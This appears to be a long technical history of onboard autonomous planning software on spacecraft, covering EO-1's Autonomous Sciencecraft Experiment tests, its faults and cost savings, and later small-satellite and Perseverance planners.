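Two of the earlier steps had exposed faults. On September 20, 2003, ASE sent a harmless command to each subsystem to check that its commands were getting through. The Advanced Land Imager rejected its command because ASE had filled in some fields incorrectly. The team had tested against a simulated imager that did not check one of the fields the real one required.

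The failure on November 19 was more serious. The recorder's processor reset while taking an image, and a monitor on the main processor responded by switching the recorder off. This erased the ASE code and the logs that might have explained the reset, which the team could not reproduce on the testbed.

The team read the code and found that the processor would reset if a memory-maintenance task did not run at least every eight seconds. One of ASE's tasks had a higher priority and, together with the work of recording the image, had kept the maintenance task waiting too long. EO-1's software engineers agreed that the maintenance task did not need the power to force a reset, and the flight software was changed to remove it. Because ASE did not run on the main processor, that processor had remained free to deal with the problem. But ASE still shared a processor with software that EO-1 needed for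 all its images, and the reset had stopped that software too.

### Rehearsals and comparison with flight

About a week before each flight test, the ASE and EO-1 teams worked out a scenario and ran it several times on the flight testbed. They checked that CASPER found a plan without conflicts and scheduled the right goals for the starting conditions, and that SCL sent its commands on time and in a safe order. In flight, CASPER made the plan itself, so nobody approved the final version, but the operators had already seen what CASPER was likely to do.

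After the flight, the team compared the satellite's logs with those from the rehearsal, checking how many repairs CASPER had needed, how long each took, and when each command went out and arrived. The team examined every difference and changed the software where necessary.

The satellite could send down only limited data about CASPER's reasoning. A 248-byte packet, sent about once a minute, recorded which conflict CASPER had worked on and how it had changed the plan, but not the alternatives it had rejected. Tran and colleagues explain that engineers could use this record to reproduce the planning on the ground if they could recreate the starting conditions. Fuller logs stayed on board until an operator requested them.

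The comparisons turned up errors that the testbed could not reveal. In flight, the command to start recording reached the instruments several seconds late, a large error for an eight-second image. The flight testbed only simulated the instruments, so the delay had not appeared there. The team changed SCL to send the command earlier. It also measured how long the image analysis took on the satellite and used those times in place of its earlier guesses.

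In one rehearsal on the testbed, ASE commanded a downlink and the simulated satellite's main processor reset, which had never happened on the real satellite. ASE's commands matched those of a normal downlink, and engineers could cause the same reset with ordinary ground commands. They concluded that the testbed was at fault and went ahead with the flight test, which succeeded.

### Five successes in each of four tasks

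The ASE team and the Space Technology 6 project had signed an agreement that defined success. ASE had to do each of four things five times:

- plan and carry out a downlink within a week of a request
- plan and take an image of a given target within two weeks of a request
- return or discard data according to its own analysis of an image
- choose and photograph a target according to its own analysis, at least once within 48 hours of the preceding image

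Each success counted for 5% of the total. A failed attempt took time but did not lower the score, so the agreement measured whether ASE could do each task, not how reliably it did so. The teams had also rehearsed every scenario, so meeting the criteria was weak evidence of how ASE would handle weeks of unrehearsed requests.

The five flights in January 2004 each included an image and a downlink, which brought the total to 50%. The other two tasks depended on image analysis and went less smoothly. On March 25, EO-1 was supposed to look for ice on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, but clouds covered the whole image and the retargeting failed. The data-discarding part of the test succeeded.

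On April 1, the target was sea ice at Prudhoe Bay, Alaska. After taking the image, the satellite was to copy the data it needed from the recorder into memory, a step called band-stripping. One analysis program would start immediately afterwards and another an hour later. If the results met a threshold scientists had set, ASE would request another image.

The band-stripping worked, but a bug in the flight software's timekeeping made SCL's check on it time out, so SCL recorded the step as a failure. Because SCL's records indicated that the data for the two analysis programs was missing, CASPER began to repair the plan.

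CASPER could no longer move or delete the first program, because it locks activities shortly before they are due and passes them to SCL. SCL found that the band-stripping had apparently failed and blocked the command. The second program was still an hour away, so CASPER could remove it from the plan. Operators learned of this at the next ground contact, when they saw SCL's warnings and found that the satellite had not analyzed the image.

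The episode showed that SCL could stop an activity when CASPER reacted too slowly, and Tran and colleagues say it demonstrated how the layers kept ASE safe. But the test failed because the safeguards responded to a false alarm. The blocked command would only have started an image-analysis program, which posed no obvious danger to the satellite, and the data that program needed was there all along. Tran and colleagues suggest that SCL should check more than one record before it treats a step as failed.

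The next test, on April 7, failed because operators sent a conventional command to clear some command counters. A table for routing commands overflowed, which reset the recorder's processor while ASE was analyzing an image of the volcano Stromboli. The original designers had made the table too small for the number of commands that now came from that processor. ASE was unavailable for several days. The ground tests had missed the problem because they did not include the many commands that operators send in normal work, and JPL concluded that testers should use the testbed as they would use the satellite.

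ASE then succeeded at both handling data and choosing a follow-up target on four flights in a row, on April 29 and May 7, 12 and 14, which raised the total from 60% to 100%. Of the 13 flights since January that counted toward the agreement, ten succeeded fully, one succeeded in part and two failed. JPL's summary lists March 25 as one of the five retargeting successes, but its detailed log marks that attempt as a failure and counts May 14 instead. By either count, ASE had met all its criteria by May 14, 2004.

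## Earth Observing-1 from 2004 to 2017: the onboard planner in daily use

The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment (ASE) completed its required tests in May 2004, but its developers kept flying it. They believed that no project manager would adopt software that had worked only as an experiment. JPL gives this as the main reason they went far beyond the 20 successes their agreement required. Within months, the operators of Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) were using ASE to run the satellite.

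### From experiment to primary system

JPL had not intended ASE to run around the clock, so it had not put the software through all the tests usual for that role. The move to full-time use was easier because EO-1 was past its main mission, and the team could take more risk with it than with a newly launched spacecraft, according to Chien, Sherwood and colleagues in *Lessons learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft on Earth Observing One*. There was also pressure to save money. NASA continued to command EO-1 while the US Geological Survey (USGS) took paid orders for images, at prices meant to recover costs that SpaceNews put at about $5 million a year.

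JPL dates EO-1's adoption of ASE as its primary operations system to November 2004 in one place and to January 2005 in others, where it adds that the software had been in use 24 hours a day since then. The operators most likely adopted ASE in November and began to run it full time in January. Even then there were interruptions. *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) reports that the longest continuous run up to April 2005 lasted three weeks.

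### The planning week before and after

Rabideau and colleagues describe how people used to plan EO-1's week. The USGS listed the requested targets that the satellite would pass over. Many were visible on each 90-minute orbit, but EO-1 could photograph only one or two. A target's priority depended on who had requested it, whether someone had paid, and whether the event there would soon be over. Scientists and engineers met a USGS representative each week to settle the list and schedule downlinks. The recorder held only about nine images, so EO-1 had to send its data down on roughly every other orbit.

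A mission planner then scheduled the turns toward each target and back. The planner also scheduled commands to spin up the reaction wheels before each group of images and stop them afterwards, because a wheel that reverses direction during an image can shake the satellite. Software identified conflicts, which the planner resolved by hand. Operators prepared each day's commands the day before and sent them as late as they reasonably could, to use the most accurate orbit data.

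Rabideau and colleagues divided this cycle into 15 steps and compared each with its replacement under ASE. The team already had funding for the steps from the uplink onward, but in 2004 it was only proposing to let software on the ground choose the targets and schedule the downlinks, turns and wheel commands. Two years later, Sherwood, Chien and colleagues described this as current practice in *Enhancing Science and Automating Operations using Onboard Autonomy*. The ground software was ASPEN, which shares its planning engine with CASPER, the planner on the satellite.

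| Steps | Before ASE | With ASE | Status in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3. Process requests, ground station schedule and orbit predictions | Ground team | Ground team | No change planned |
| 4. Set target priorities | People | People | No change planned |
| 5–8. Select targets; schedule downlinks, turns and wheel commands | People | ASPEN, on the ground | Proposed |
| 9. Uplink | Command sequence | Goals | Funded |
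| 10. Load the plan on board | Timed sequence enters a queue | CASPER makes a plan from the goals | Funded |
| 11. Execute | Satellite runs the sequence | SCL, the executive, runs and monitors the plan | Funded |
| 12–13. Reprioritize and replace targets | People | Image analysis on board | Funded |
| 14. Reschedule | People | CASPER | Funded |
| 15. Uplink the changes | New command sequence | No uplink needed | Funded |

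Both papers also discuss sending EO-1 a week of goals at once, so that it could fly for a week without new instructions. The operators do not seem to have done this. JPL's fault reports from late 2004 describe goal files sent up daily, covering the next day's images and ground contacts. Orbit predictions become less accurate over a week, so the satellite would still have needed daily corrections to avoid taking slightly worse images.

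### What people still decided

People continued to rank the targets, and ASPEN chose the highest-ranked ones that fit in the plan. The ranking was strict, so ASPEN would drop any number of lower-ranked images to keep one higher-ranked image. ASPEN picked downlinks from the available ground contacts, which still came from NASA's ground station schedule. The flight dynamics team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center still supplied the orbit data and pointing directions.

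Engineers requested jobs such as instrument calibrations through a web page, and the software turned most of these requests into commands. When EO-1 had to adjust its orbit, ASPEN only reserved the time, and the flight dynamics team wrote the exact command sequence, as it had before ASE.

People still set up any follow-up image in advance, as they had for the flight tests. If scientists wanted EO-1 to look for an eruption and photograph it again if it found one, the ground team had to find room for the second image in the weekly schedule. If there was no room, the team kept the first image but removed the analysis that could have triggered the second. JPL considered dropping the first image too, but found that this left gaps in the schedule that other images did not always fill.

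On an ordinary day, the ground software had already chosen the images and downlinks before CASPER received them. The procedures that Sherwood and colleagues list also include running ASE's selected observations on a testbed before the uplink, much like the rehearsals before the flight tests. CASPER still filled in the details on board and could drop an image that no longer fitted.

### Requests from other sensors

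CASPER's freedom to drop images became more important as requests began to arrive from other sensors. EO-1 took detailed pictures of small areas, but it had as few as five chances in 16 days to photograph a given place near the equator. Two other NASA satellites, Terra and Aqua, covered the whole Earth several times a day in much less detail. The team linked EO-1 to both satellites and to ground instruments, such as tiltmeters on the Hawaiian volcano Kilauea and temperature sensors in a Wisconsin lake, in a network it called a "sensorweb".

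Scientists wrote rules that determined which alerts led to a request. Kilauea is active so often that a volcanologist might require several sensors to report activity with high confidence. For a quieter volcano, such as Piton de la Fournaise, one low-confidence alert might be enough. When an alert matched a rule, software sent a request to ASPEN without anyone reviewing it.

Each request then had to pass two checks. ASPEN first tested whether the image would fit into EO-1's schedule, given its priority and the satellite's limits, and only feasible requests were sent to the satellite. But ASPEN worked from the last plan the ground had sent, and the satellite might have changed that plan since. It might, for example, have added a follow-up image of its own or filled more of the recorder than expected. CASPER therefore checked the request again against the current plan and left the image out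 if it did not fit, so scientists could not be sure of getting an image even after their request had been sent.

CASPER ignored any goal due to start within 40 minutes because it needed that time to resolve conflicts, so ASPEN requested only images at least two hours after the uplink. For images further ahead, CASPER could delete a request to resolve a conflict and restore it later if room opened up.

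CASPER could also delete activities to cover a power shortage that did not exist. If a device was due to be on at 10:00, SCL had to send the command a little earlier to allow for delays. If the device came on before 10:00, CASPER added the power it was already drawing to the power it was due to draw from 10:00. The plan then seemed to run short of power later in the day, and in the worst case CASPER deleted activities in response. The double counting ended by 10:00, but the activities might already have been deleted.

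Other sensors had triggered more than 700 EO-1 images by the time of Sherwood and colleagues' 2006 account.

### Faults in daily use

By July 2005, JPL had counted about 25 anomalies in more than 22 months of flights with ASE. Four had caused the loss of images, and anomalies were generally more frequent after new software releases. JPL describes 14 cases in detail, ten of which occurred after May 2004. It classes five of these ten as errors in the models of the satellite, three as operator errors and two as software errors.

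The first of the ten came on July 14, 2004, when EO-1 was in contact with a ground station but did not start sending its images. SCL's model required the transceiver's voltage and current to be at the right level before the satellite switched it on, but those readings were valid only once it was on. Ground tests had missed the error because the testbed's simulation always supplied the "on" values. Operators saw SCL's warnings and started the downlink themselves. SCL had meanwhile stopped the satellite from going on to erase the images, because its model required a successful downlink first. The team removed the voltage constraint.

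A constraint also caused the trouble on January 31, 2005, but only because operators had stepped in. They had made an unscheduled contact with EO-1 and switched on its transceiver by hand. CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to be switched on only when it was off. The plan for the next scheduled contact included switching it on, which now broke the constraint, so CASPER deleted the contact. The operators removed the conflict by switching the transceiver off when they had finished, but by then too little time remained before the deleted contact for CASPER to restore it safely.

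CASPER had repaired the plan too early, because the conflict would have disappeared by itself. The developers were working on a version that would delay such repairs, but it was still experimental, so they removed the constraint instead, after judging that this posed no risk to the satellite. Chien and colleagues treat the case as an example of a general problem, in which the planner registers operators' commands as unexplained changes in the satellite.

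Operators had already caused three problems with the goal files or their contents in late 2004:

- On November 15, one procedure loaded the goal file into one part of memory and a second procedure copied it from another. CASPER received random data, rejected it and restored its existing plan.
- On December 1, a last-minute request arrived too late for one of its supporting activities. CASPER filtered out that activity and then had to delete the image that depended on it.
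- On December 6, the daily plan gave two consecutive images the same file number, which planners assigned by hand. The recorder could not store the second image. The team had left this constraint out of CASPER to save memory and reduce risk.

The team responded by changing its ground procedures. Software began generating the upload procedure and checking for duplicate numbers, and each goal file had a deadline after which operators would not send it.

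On February 21, 2005, a fault in CASPER's own scheduling caused EO-1 to lose 11 images. While trying to separate two overlapping images, CASPER put the satellite into a state that conflicted with every later image. Nothing in the plan corrected that state, so CASPER kept deleting images. Operators noticed only when the expected images did not arrive during ground contacts. They stopped ASE and replayed its telemetry to find the cause, and the developers patched the scheduling algorithm.

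Despite the patch, CASPER again had trouble with two overlapping images on June 19. It committed to opening the instrument covers without a matching command to close them, and later images began to disappear from the plan. This time, the plan still included a command to turn the satellite back toward the Earth. SCL's script for that turn required closed covers, so SCL closed them first, which ended the conflicts without help from the ground. The developers sent up another patch.

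The last of the four failures that were hardest for the operators came on May 2, when ASE missed two scheduled contacts in a row. The operators started the second one by hand and received telemetry from every part of ASE except CASPER, which had stopped. New ground software had deleted the goal file from the satellite while CASPER was still reading it. The code that read the file, which came from an outside supplier, could not handle the deletion and could not be patched. The team changed the ground procedure so that it would not delete a file in use.

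JPL classes the May failure as a software error and the January failure as a modeling error. Those labels correctly describe what went wrong on the satellite, but both failures began with an action from the ground that the onboard software could not handle. Including the three operator errors, five of the ten cases started in the interaction between the ground and the planner. Testing the planner alone would not have revealed these problems. Testers would also have had to imitate operators' routine work, as JPL had already learned from a failed flight test in April 2004.

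### Taking over and starting again

Operators could recover from these faults because EO-1 still accepted direct commands and they were in contact with it about five times a day, for ten minutes at a time. They soon noticed a missed downlink, and could then start the contact by hand, shut ASE down and return to ordinary command sequences while they looked for the cause. A plan that lost images was harder to spot, as in the February case.

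Control could also return to the conventional system automatically. In early 2005, soon after a new release, CASPER crashed during an apparently idle period. The fault response restarted the recorder's processor, where ASE ran, and EO-1 went back to conventional control. JPL dates the crash to February 7, but Chien and colleagues place it in January.

The operators and developers then had to decide how long to keep ASE off if they could not explain the crash. They had faced the same question in November 2003, when the recorder shut down during a test. They agreed then on a list of checks and decided to resume test flights within three weeks, even without an explanation. They also planned to photograph a ground station on the next attempt, so that they would receive live data if the fault came back. They found the cause after two and a half weeks.

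In 2005 the operators suggested a limit of two weeks. By then ASE had worked for about a year and taken 800 images. Attempts to reproduce the crash on the testbed failed, but a review of the new code showed that an image-summary program was writing its results into memory that CASPER used. Resuming without an explanation would have been risky, but the risk was limited because EO-1 had been able to fall back on its old system after the crash.

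Chien and colleagues attribute the agreement on such rules to years of close contact. JPL developers had spent long periods at Goddard watching the operators work, and the operators had learned how the software planned. Attitudes to risk partly reversed. Some developers had become very cautious, and operators were often more willing than those developers to test and use the software.

A full software release took three weeks to upload and days to check out, and the team managed only four in about 18 months. Between releases, the team could fix a fault by patching the software on board, which might introduce new errors, or give the operators a workaround, which meant more work and more chances for mistakes. Changes to a model were easier, since they needed only a new file and a restart.

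For later releases, the team also cut back its testing, mainly to what it had changed. Exhaustive tests had been invaluable early on, but they now took months and found little. Testing less may have let some faults through, since anomalies clustered after releases, but repeating the old tests would not necessarily have caught them. For example, the team had tested the image-summary program on the ground, but the testbed had no real recorder and therefore no valid image data.

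### What it saved

In August 2005, JPL reported annual operating costs for EO-1 of $3.6 million in fiscal 2005 and $1.6 million in fiscal 2006. The second figure was a budget, since fiscal 2006 had not yet begun. JPL credited ASE with about $1 million of the reduction, an estimate that came from EO-1's mission manager.

Sherwood and colleagues give a more detailed comparison. The operations team estimated what it would cost to take about 100 images a week with and without ASE, using past spending where possible:

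| Annual cost | Without ASE | With ASE | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and sequence generation | $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Observation planning | $1,140,000 | $720,000 | $420,000 |
| Total | $1,940,000 | $920,000 | $1,020,000 |

These totals are lower than JPL's because they cover only planning, but the saving is almost the same. Sherwood and colleagues add that EO-1 stayed within the new budget from October 2005 to February 2006.

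Much of the saving came from software on the ground. ASPEN took over some of the work of choosing images and building schedules, and goal files were sent to the spacecraft automatically, so fewer operators had to work at weekends. A mission could automate much of this without putting a planner on board. With fewer people on shift, operators may have been slower to take manual control, though neither account discusses this.

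Chien and colleagues call the cost savings instrumental in extending EO-1's mission from 2005 to 2007. Steve Chien, who led ASE, also said in the Space.com article *Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow* that the savings had likely driven the extension to October 2007.

ASE also made last-minute changes easier. Under the old procedures, planners chose most targets 6 to 12 days ahead, and a late change required a lot of manual work. With ASE, scientists could routinely ask for a new target two days ahead. When hardware problems disabled two ground stations that normally handled more than half of EO-1's contacts, the team produced new schedules within hours.

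EO-1 could respond even faster on its own. During a test on May 7, 2004, it photographed the Antarctic volcano Erebus at 13:40 GMT and had detected increased heat by 14:47. By 15:03, CASPER had scheduled a second image of Erebus in place of one of the volcano Stromboli. A summary reached the ground at 15:58, and EO-1 took the second image at 20:10. Chien and colleagues estimate that the same response would previously have taken 12 to 26 days, mostly waiting for data and for the next planning cycle.

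### What the "100-fold" gain measures

JPL's best-known figure for ASE is a more than 100-fold increase in scientific return. It comes from comparing the data that EO-1 collected with the data it needed to send down:

| Subject | Collected (MB) | Returned by ASE (MB) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 33,750 | 294 | 115 |
| Ice | 38,100 | 304 | 125 |
| Floods | 25,500 | 239 | 106 |
| Total | 97,350 | 837 | 116 |

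The ratio measures how much the image analysis could reduce the data needed to tell scientists what they wanted to know, for example by sending only the outline of a flood. That is valuable for a probe with a slow link to Earth. The reduction came from the image analysis rather than the planner, and it does not mean that EO-1 observed 100 times as many eruptions or that scientists learned 100 times as much.

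JPL nevertheless puts a dollar value on the gain from ASE. At $1,000 per image, eight images a day and 300 working days a year, it values EO-1's ordinary output at $2.4 million a year. It then assumes that ASE increases this tenfold, which it calls conservative, for an extra $21.6 million a year. This estimate is much less well supported than the saving in operating costs, because customers were paying for whole images and JPL doesn't show that they would have paid ten times as much for summaries.

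EO-1 was also taking about 16 images a day, more than the several its designers had planned. Chien and colleagues credit much of this increase to the operations team, which had made most of the easy gains in automation before ASE flew.

### The later record

EO-1 had taken more than 1,500 images under ASE by April 2005 and more than 3,000 by that August. *The EO-1 Autonomous Sciencecraft* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2007) reports a total of more than 11,000 since the validation tests. The satellite had analyzed an image and triggered another observation itself more than 1,500 times. By then, ASE had run full time for over two years and was still the primary planning system.

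These later totals count only successes. JPL's detailed list of anomalies ends in June 2005, after only about half a year of full-time use, which is too early to tell whether faults became rarer as the software matured. The operators did continue to find ASE worth using, since they kept it in service for years while the old flight software and direct commands were still available.

The satellite's slow processor still limited ASE. Tech Briefs reports that after a decade of flight, ASE still took about an hour to analyze an image and respond. Engineers had built a prototype scheduler for later spacecraft and expected it to reduce this to minutes. EO-1's mission ended in 2017.

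## Small satellites: IPEX, OPS-SAT and CogniSAT-6

Much of the testing on Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) was meant to ensure that the planner could not damage an expensive satellite. Since 2013, engineers have tried related software on CubeSats, small satellites built from standard ten-centimeter cubes. Losing a CubeSat matters far less, so its operators can ask for less evidence in advance that the software is safe. Published accounts suggest that they did so in some respects, and relied more on limiting the harm the software could do.

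### IPEX, a planner that could not aim its cameras

The Intelligent Payload Experiment (IPEX), a joint project of JPL and California Polytechnic State University, reached orbit on December 6, 2013. It was a single cube with five cameras, and its solar panels produced 1 to 1.5 watts. It was meant to test methods for HyspIRI, a proposed NASA satellite that would collect far more data than it could quickly send to the ground.

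IPEX used the same planner as EO-1, CASPER, to run its cameras and image processing. *Onboard Autonomy on the Intelligent Payload EXperiment (IPEX) Cubesat Mission* (Chien, Doubleday and colleagues, 2014) describes how software on the ground predicted where the satellite would pass and produced a baseline schedule for several days. CASPER changed that schedule on board when an activity ran long, used more power than expected or produced a larger file. It could also schedule a follow-up picture if the image analysis found something, or add low-priority pictures that nobody had scheduled.

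CASPER could use the cameras and the faster of the two processors only during time windows that it received as input. Noise from the payload electronics made it harder for the satellite to receive commands, so the windows protected the operators' ability to step in.

Magnets kept IPEX steady in the Earth's magnetic field, but it had no means of turning toward a target. One of the first steps in processing an image was therefore to estimate whether it showed the Earth at all. Because the planner did not control pointing, it could not make an EO-1-style error and point an open instrument at the sun.

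If the battery ran very low, CASPER blocked work on the faster processor until the charge recovered. If storage filled up because downlinks were slower than predicted, CASPER could delete old data that was unlikely ever to reach the ground. The operating system restarted the main flight programs if they stopped. The low-battery response was part of CASPER, so a fault in the planner could have disabled it. Chien and colleagues mention separate software that monitored the satellite's health, but don't say whether it would have protected the battery if CASPER failed.

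By April 2014, IPEX had completed more than 40 days of autonomous operations, processed over 450 images and met all its success criteria. More than 93 of its scenes were autonomous responses. Like those for Deep Space 1 (DS1), the criteria required the mission to demonstrate abilities rather than reach a given reliability. *IPEX (CP8, Intelligent Payload Experiment)*, an entry in Nanosats.eu's small-satellite database, lists the satellite as operational until January 30, 2015.

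The only failures Chien and colleagues report were in image analysis. They trained one program on just four labeled pictures from a balloon flight. It was more than 95% accurate on the two scenes they show but failed, as they expected, on dark terrain and in sun glare. They don't provide an anomaly list like EO-1's, so the planner may have had faults they left out.

They don't describe how they tested the planner before launch either. In a later talk, *Trusted AI on Mars* (2025), Steve Chien groups IPEX with EO-1 as missions that relied more than Perseverance did on running whole scenarios. That suggests IPEX's team rehearsed its operations, but it doesn't show how many scenarios the team ran or what it required before launch.

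### OPS-SAT, built to survive bad software

The European Space Agency (ESA) launched OPS-SAT in December 2019 to test software too risky for an ordinary mission. One experiment was an onboard planner. *Goal-Oriented Onboard Autonomous Operations* (Silva, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first attempt to use artificial intelligence for onboard autonomy on an ESA mission in flight, and says DS1 and EO-1 inspired the work.

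In their system, an image classifier picked out areas of interest, a planner turned users' goals into schedules with flexible start times, and an executive carried out the schedules. Like DS1's planner and unlike CASPER, the planner built each schedule from scratch.

Silva and colleagues promise first results from simulations and an in-flight demonstration, but their conference abstract contains none. It confirms that they developed the planner for OPS-SAT, but not how much of the system ran in orbit or whether any schedule made there worked. According to ESA's list of publications, a different team later wrote about using an app called SmartCam to plan image acquisition on the same satellite.

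There is better evidence that ESA delegated the sorting of images. The team trained the software on almost 5,000 of OPS-SAT's pictures, and ESA's *Interplanetary internet & cameras in space* reports that the software's predictions were so accurate that the team soon let it work without supervision. The operators wanted a track record before they delegated this decision, but the decision was minor, since a mistake would affect only which pictures they kept.

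OPS-SAT's designers assumed that experiments would go wrong. eoPortal's *OPS-SAT (Operations nanoSatellite)*, an entry in an online directory of missions, lists their rules. The satellite had to be safe even when its processor was not running, and operators on the ground always had to be able to recover any unit. The designers could not assume that any unit would always work, and they had to keep the cost below €2 million.

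Engineers at Graz University of Technology divided OPS-SAT into modules, and an autonomous safety system could isolate or reset each one. AlphaGalileo's *Austrian Mini-Satellite OPS-SAT Burns Up after Successful Mission* credits this system with allowing ESA to open the satellite to universities and companies. Airbus used it to test a complete replacement for the onboard software.

This design let ESA fly an experiment without being sure it would work, as long as ESA was sure it could regain control of the satellite afterwards. DS1's operators could also switch off their experiment, but their probe had an asteroid flyby two months later. OPS-SAT had no other mission to put at risk, although a faulty experiment could still waste its own time in orbit.

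### CogniSAT-6, a decision in under 90 seconds

When EO-1 detected heat at the volcano Erebus in 2004, it took a second picture about six and a half hours after the first. In July 2025, CogniSAT-6 began testing dynamic targeting, a technique in which a satellite responds within a single pass over a target. The British company Open Cosmos built the satellite, a six-unit CubeSat, with a payload from the Irish company Ubotica. JPL wrote the targeting software.

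CogniSAT-6 orbits about 500 km up and has only one camera, so it has to look ahead and then turn back. Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, set out the procedure:

1. The satellite tilts 40 to 50 degrees forward and photographs ground that it will pass over 60 to 90 seconds later.
2. It starts to turn back toward the ground below while its processor analyzes the picture.
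3. A neural network marks the clouds, and the software calculates how cloudy each position across the satellite's track is.
4. The software finds the least cloudy strip of a fixed width and looks up the matching roll angle, or sideways tilt, in a table that people have prepared on the ground.
5. The satellite takes its main picture at that angle.

The software had to analyze the picture and choose a roll angle within six seconds. Nobody on the ground could have approved the choice in time, but people had already made most of the other decisions. They had picked the place and time of each test, and the software could choose only angles from their table. The table also corrected for the Earth's rotation, which can move a target at the equator sideways by up to about 42 km in 90 seconds.

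NASA adds that the satellite cancels the picture if the view is cloudy, which saves storage for another target. But the steps that Chien and colleagues list always end with a roll angle and include no threshold for cancelling, so the tests may have covered only the choice of where to look.

CogniSAT-6 made far narrower decisions than EO-1 did. It chose how to carry out one observation that people had already scheduled, and it had no planner that could rearrange other activities in response to a picture. If the software misjudged the clouds, the likely result was one poor picture.

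The team had run eight flight tests by August 29, 2025, including one over Brazil on July 17 and one over the Democratic Republic of Congo on August 1. In the Congo test, the satellite reached its new orientation in 60 to 70 seconds, not counting the time it needed to settle. From the satellite's performance, Chien and colleagues concluded that it could look ahead by 45 degrees instead of 50. This reduces the available time from 90 seconds to 74 but gives a less distorted view.

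The tests also showed that the camera's color bands, which it reads one after another, did not line up at the steep 50-degree viewing angle. This affected a classifier that used several bands, so the team switched to one that needed only a single band and began testing a correction for the misalignment. Because a failed test did little harm, the team could find and fix such problems in orbit.

Chien and colleagues call the demonstration a success but do not report how much clearer the pictures were than ones taken straight down. Eight tests would be too few to measure a small improvement. Ubotica describes CogniSAT-6 as the first Earth-observing satellite to look ahead and retarget itself without human involvement. Chien and colleagues note that an instrument on the Japanese satellite GOSAT-2 already used a look-ahead sensor to avoid clouds, so Ubotica's claim may be true only if retargeting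 means turning the whole satellite.

Few satellites could use the method at present. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025) cites the cloud-avoidance tests as a successful demonstration but notes that highly agile sensors are rare.

### FAME and other tests up to late 2026

JPL also wants satellites to pass requests to one another. Its Federated Autonomous MEasurement project (FAME) aims to connect spacecraft operated by different companies and agencies. A scientist would request a measurement, and software would divide the work among the operators. A satellite that detected a wildfire could prompt another to photograph it. If weather, a fault or a competing request prevented an observation, the software would issue a replacement request.

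FAME has no central controller because each institution remains responsible for its own satellites (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Asset New Observing Systems Flight Demonstration*). The shared software allocates requests, and the operators or their own scheduling systems fit them into each satellite's schedule. Some satellites with specialized instruments will probably only receive requests and not analyze images on board.

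Chien dates FAME's first flights to fall 2024, but JPL gives summer 2025 as the formal start. The earlier flights tested parts of the system. On November 2, 2024, for example, CogniSAT-6 took a picture and mapped the surface water in it. By May 2025 the team was preparing demonstrations on three spacecraft and had published results on image analysis, but not on planning or sharing requests.

JPL planned to have FAME on seven spacecraft by spring 2026 and on 20 by late 2027, with a more ambitious target of 60 by summer 2028. In April 2026, Open Cosmos (2026) announced that two of its satellites would take part. Loft Orbital (2026), a company that runs other organizations' software on its satellites, announced in June that its demonstrations would begin that month. These announcements do not show how well the shared scheduling works. NASA's *FAME* describes the project's aims and lists its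 papers but gives no flight results.

In August 2026, Sedaro and Shield AI announced flight tests of Shield AI's Hivemind software on a satellite in low Earth orbit. According to donmcgee (2026), writing for SmallSat News, Hivemind managed imaging, health checks, battery charge and pointing over consecutive 24-hour periods without real-time intervention by operators. This is a broader set of tasks than CogniSAT-6's software handled. But a satellite following an ordinary stored sequence also needs no real-time intervention, so it is unclear from this description how much of the plan people had approved beforehand.

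Ubotica has extended its onboard autonomy from choosing a view to scheduling as well. SatNews reported the company's demonstration in *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (November 2026).

### What a costly mission can take from these records

Space agencies usually prefer components that have already flown, and new software can get that experience cheaply on small satellites. IPEX showed that CASPER could run on a second spacecraft with a different processor and operating system. This is useful evidence about the general-purpose part of the planner. DS1's developers had done too little testing of that part of their own software.

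IPEX's record is much weaker evidence about the model of the spacecraft, which engineers have to rewrite for each mission. Errors in such models had caused many of EO-1's anomalies. A Mars rover's planner has to allow for motors that need heating and a battery that must last the night, and IPEX's record could not show whether engineers had described those constraints correctly.

The records are also short. Suppose that IPEX's planner had no failures in its first 40 days, and that each day carried the same independent risk. A planner with a 7% chance of failure per day would still get through 40 days without one about 5% of the time (0.93^40 ≈ 0.05). So a perfect record would only make daily failure rates above roughly 7% unlikely, and a mission that must work for years needs a far lower rate. More flights would help only to the extent that they resembled that mission.

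An expensive mission also cannot copy all the protections used on small satellites. OPS-SAT's engineers could design the whole satellite to expect software failures, and ESA could accept the loss of an experiment. A rover can also wait in a safe state while engineers look for a fault, but each lost day delays an expensive mission. Its planner therefore has to be dependable as well as safe. JPL had already flown CASPER on two satellites when it developed a planner for Perseverance, but it still tested the new planner in a separate campaign.

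## Perseverance: how its onboard planner works and what the ground still fixes

Perseverance's Onboard Planner (OBP) is part of a larger system, Simple Planner, which also includes ground tools and procedures. OBP schedules the activities that people have prepared, the heating of the hardware those activities need, and the rover's sleep. Some of the JPL engineers behind OBP had worked on EO-1's planner, CASPER, but they gave OBP a narrower job. Unlike EO-1's software, it cannot request new observations.

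### Time and energy left over

In master/sub-master operations, the master sequence starts each main activity at a fixed time, and a sub-master sequence runs the individual steps. If an activity finishes early, the rover waits for the next start time.

Waiting uses energy as well as time. A nuclear generator supplies power continuously, but the rover uses more than that while its computer is on, so the battery recovers only when the rover sleeps.

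Planners could not solve this by shortening their estimates. Gaines, Chien and colleagues (2022) explain in *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* that an activity running too long can force the rover to cancel the next one and everything that depends on it. The team then has to work out where the plan broke down before it can make a new one. Planners choose durations long enough to keep such cancellations to fewer than one in 100 plans.

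Cautious planning left the unused time found in the Curiosity study, which Parjan and Gaines put at 28% on average and Gaines and colleagues at "more than 20%". Battery forecasts were also cautious. *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner* (Gaines, 2022) shows that the predicted and actual charge differed by up to 20% in one of the three campaigns. On a later sol, Curiosity's team dropped an activity for the rover's mineral analyzer and shortened its weather observations because the predicted charge was too low.

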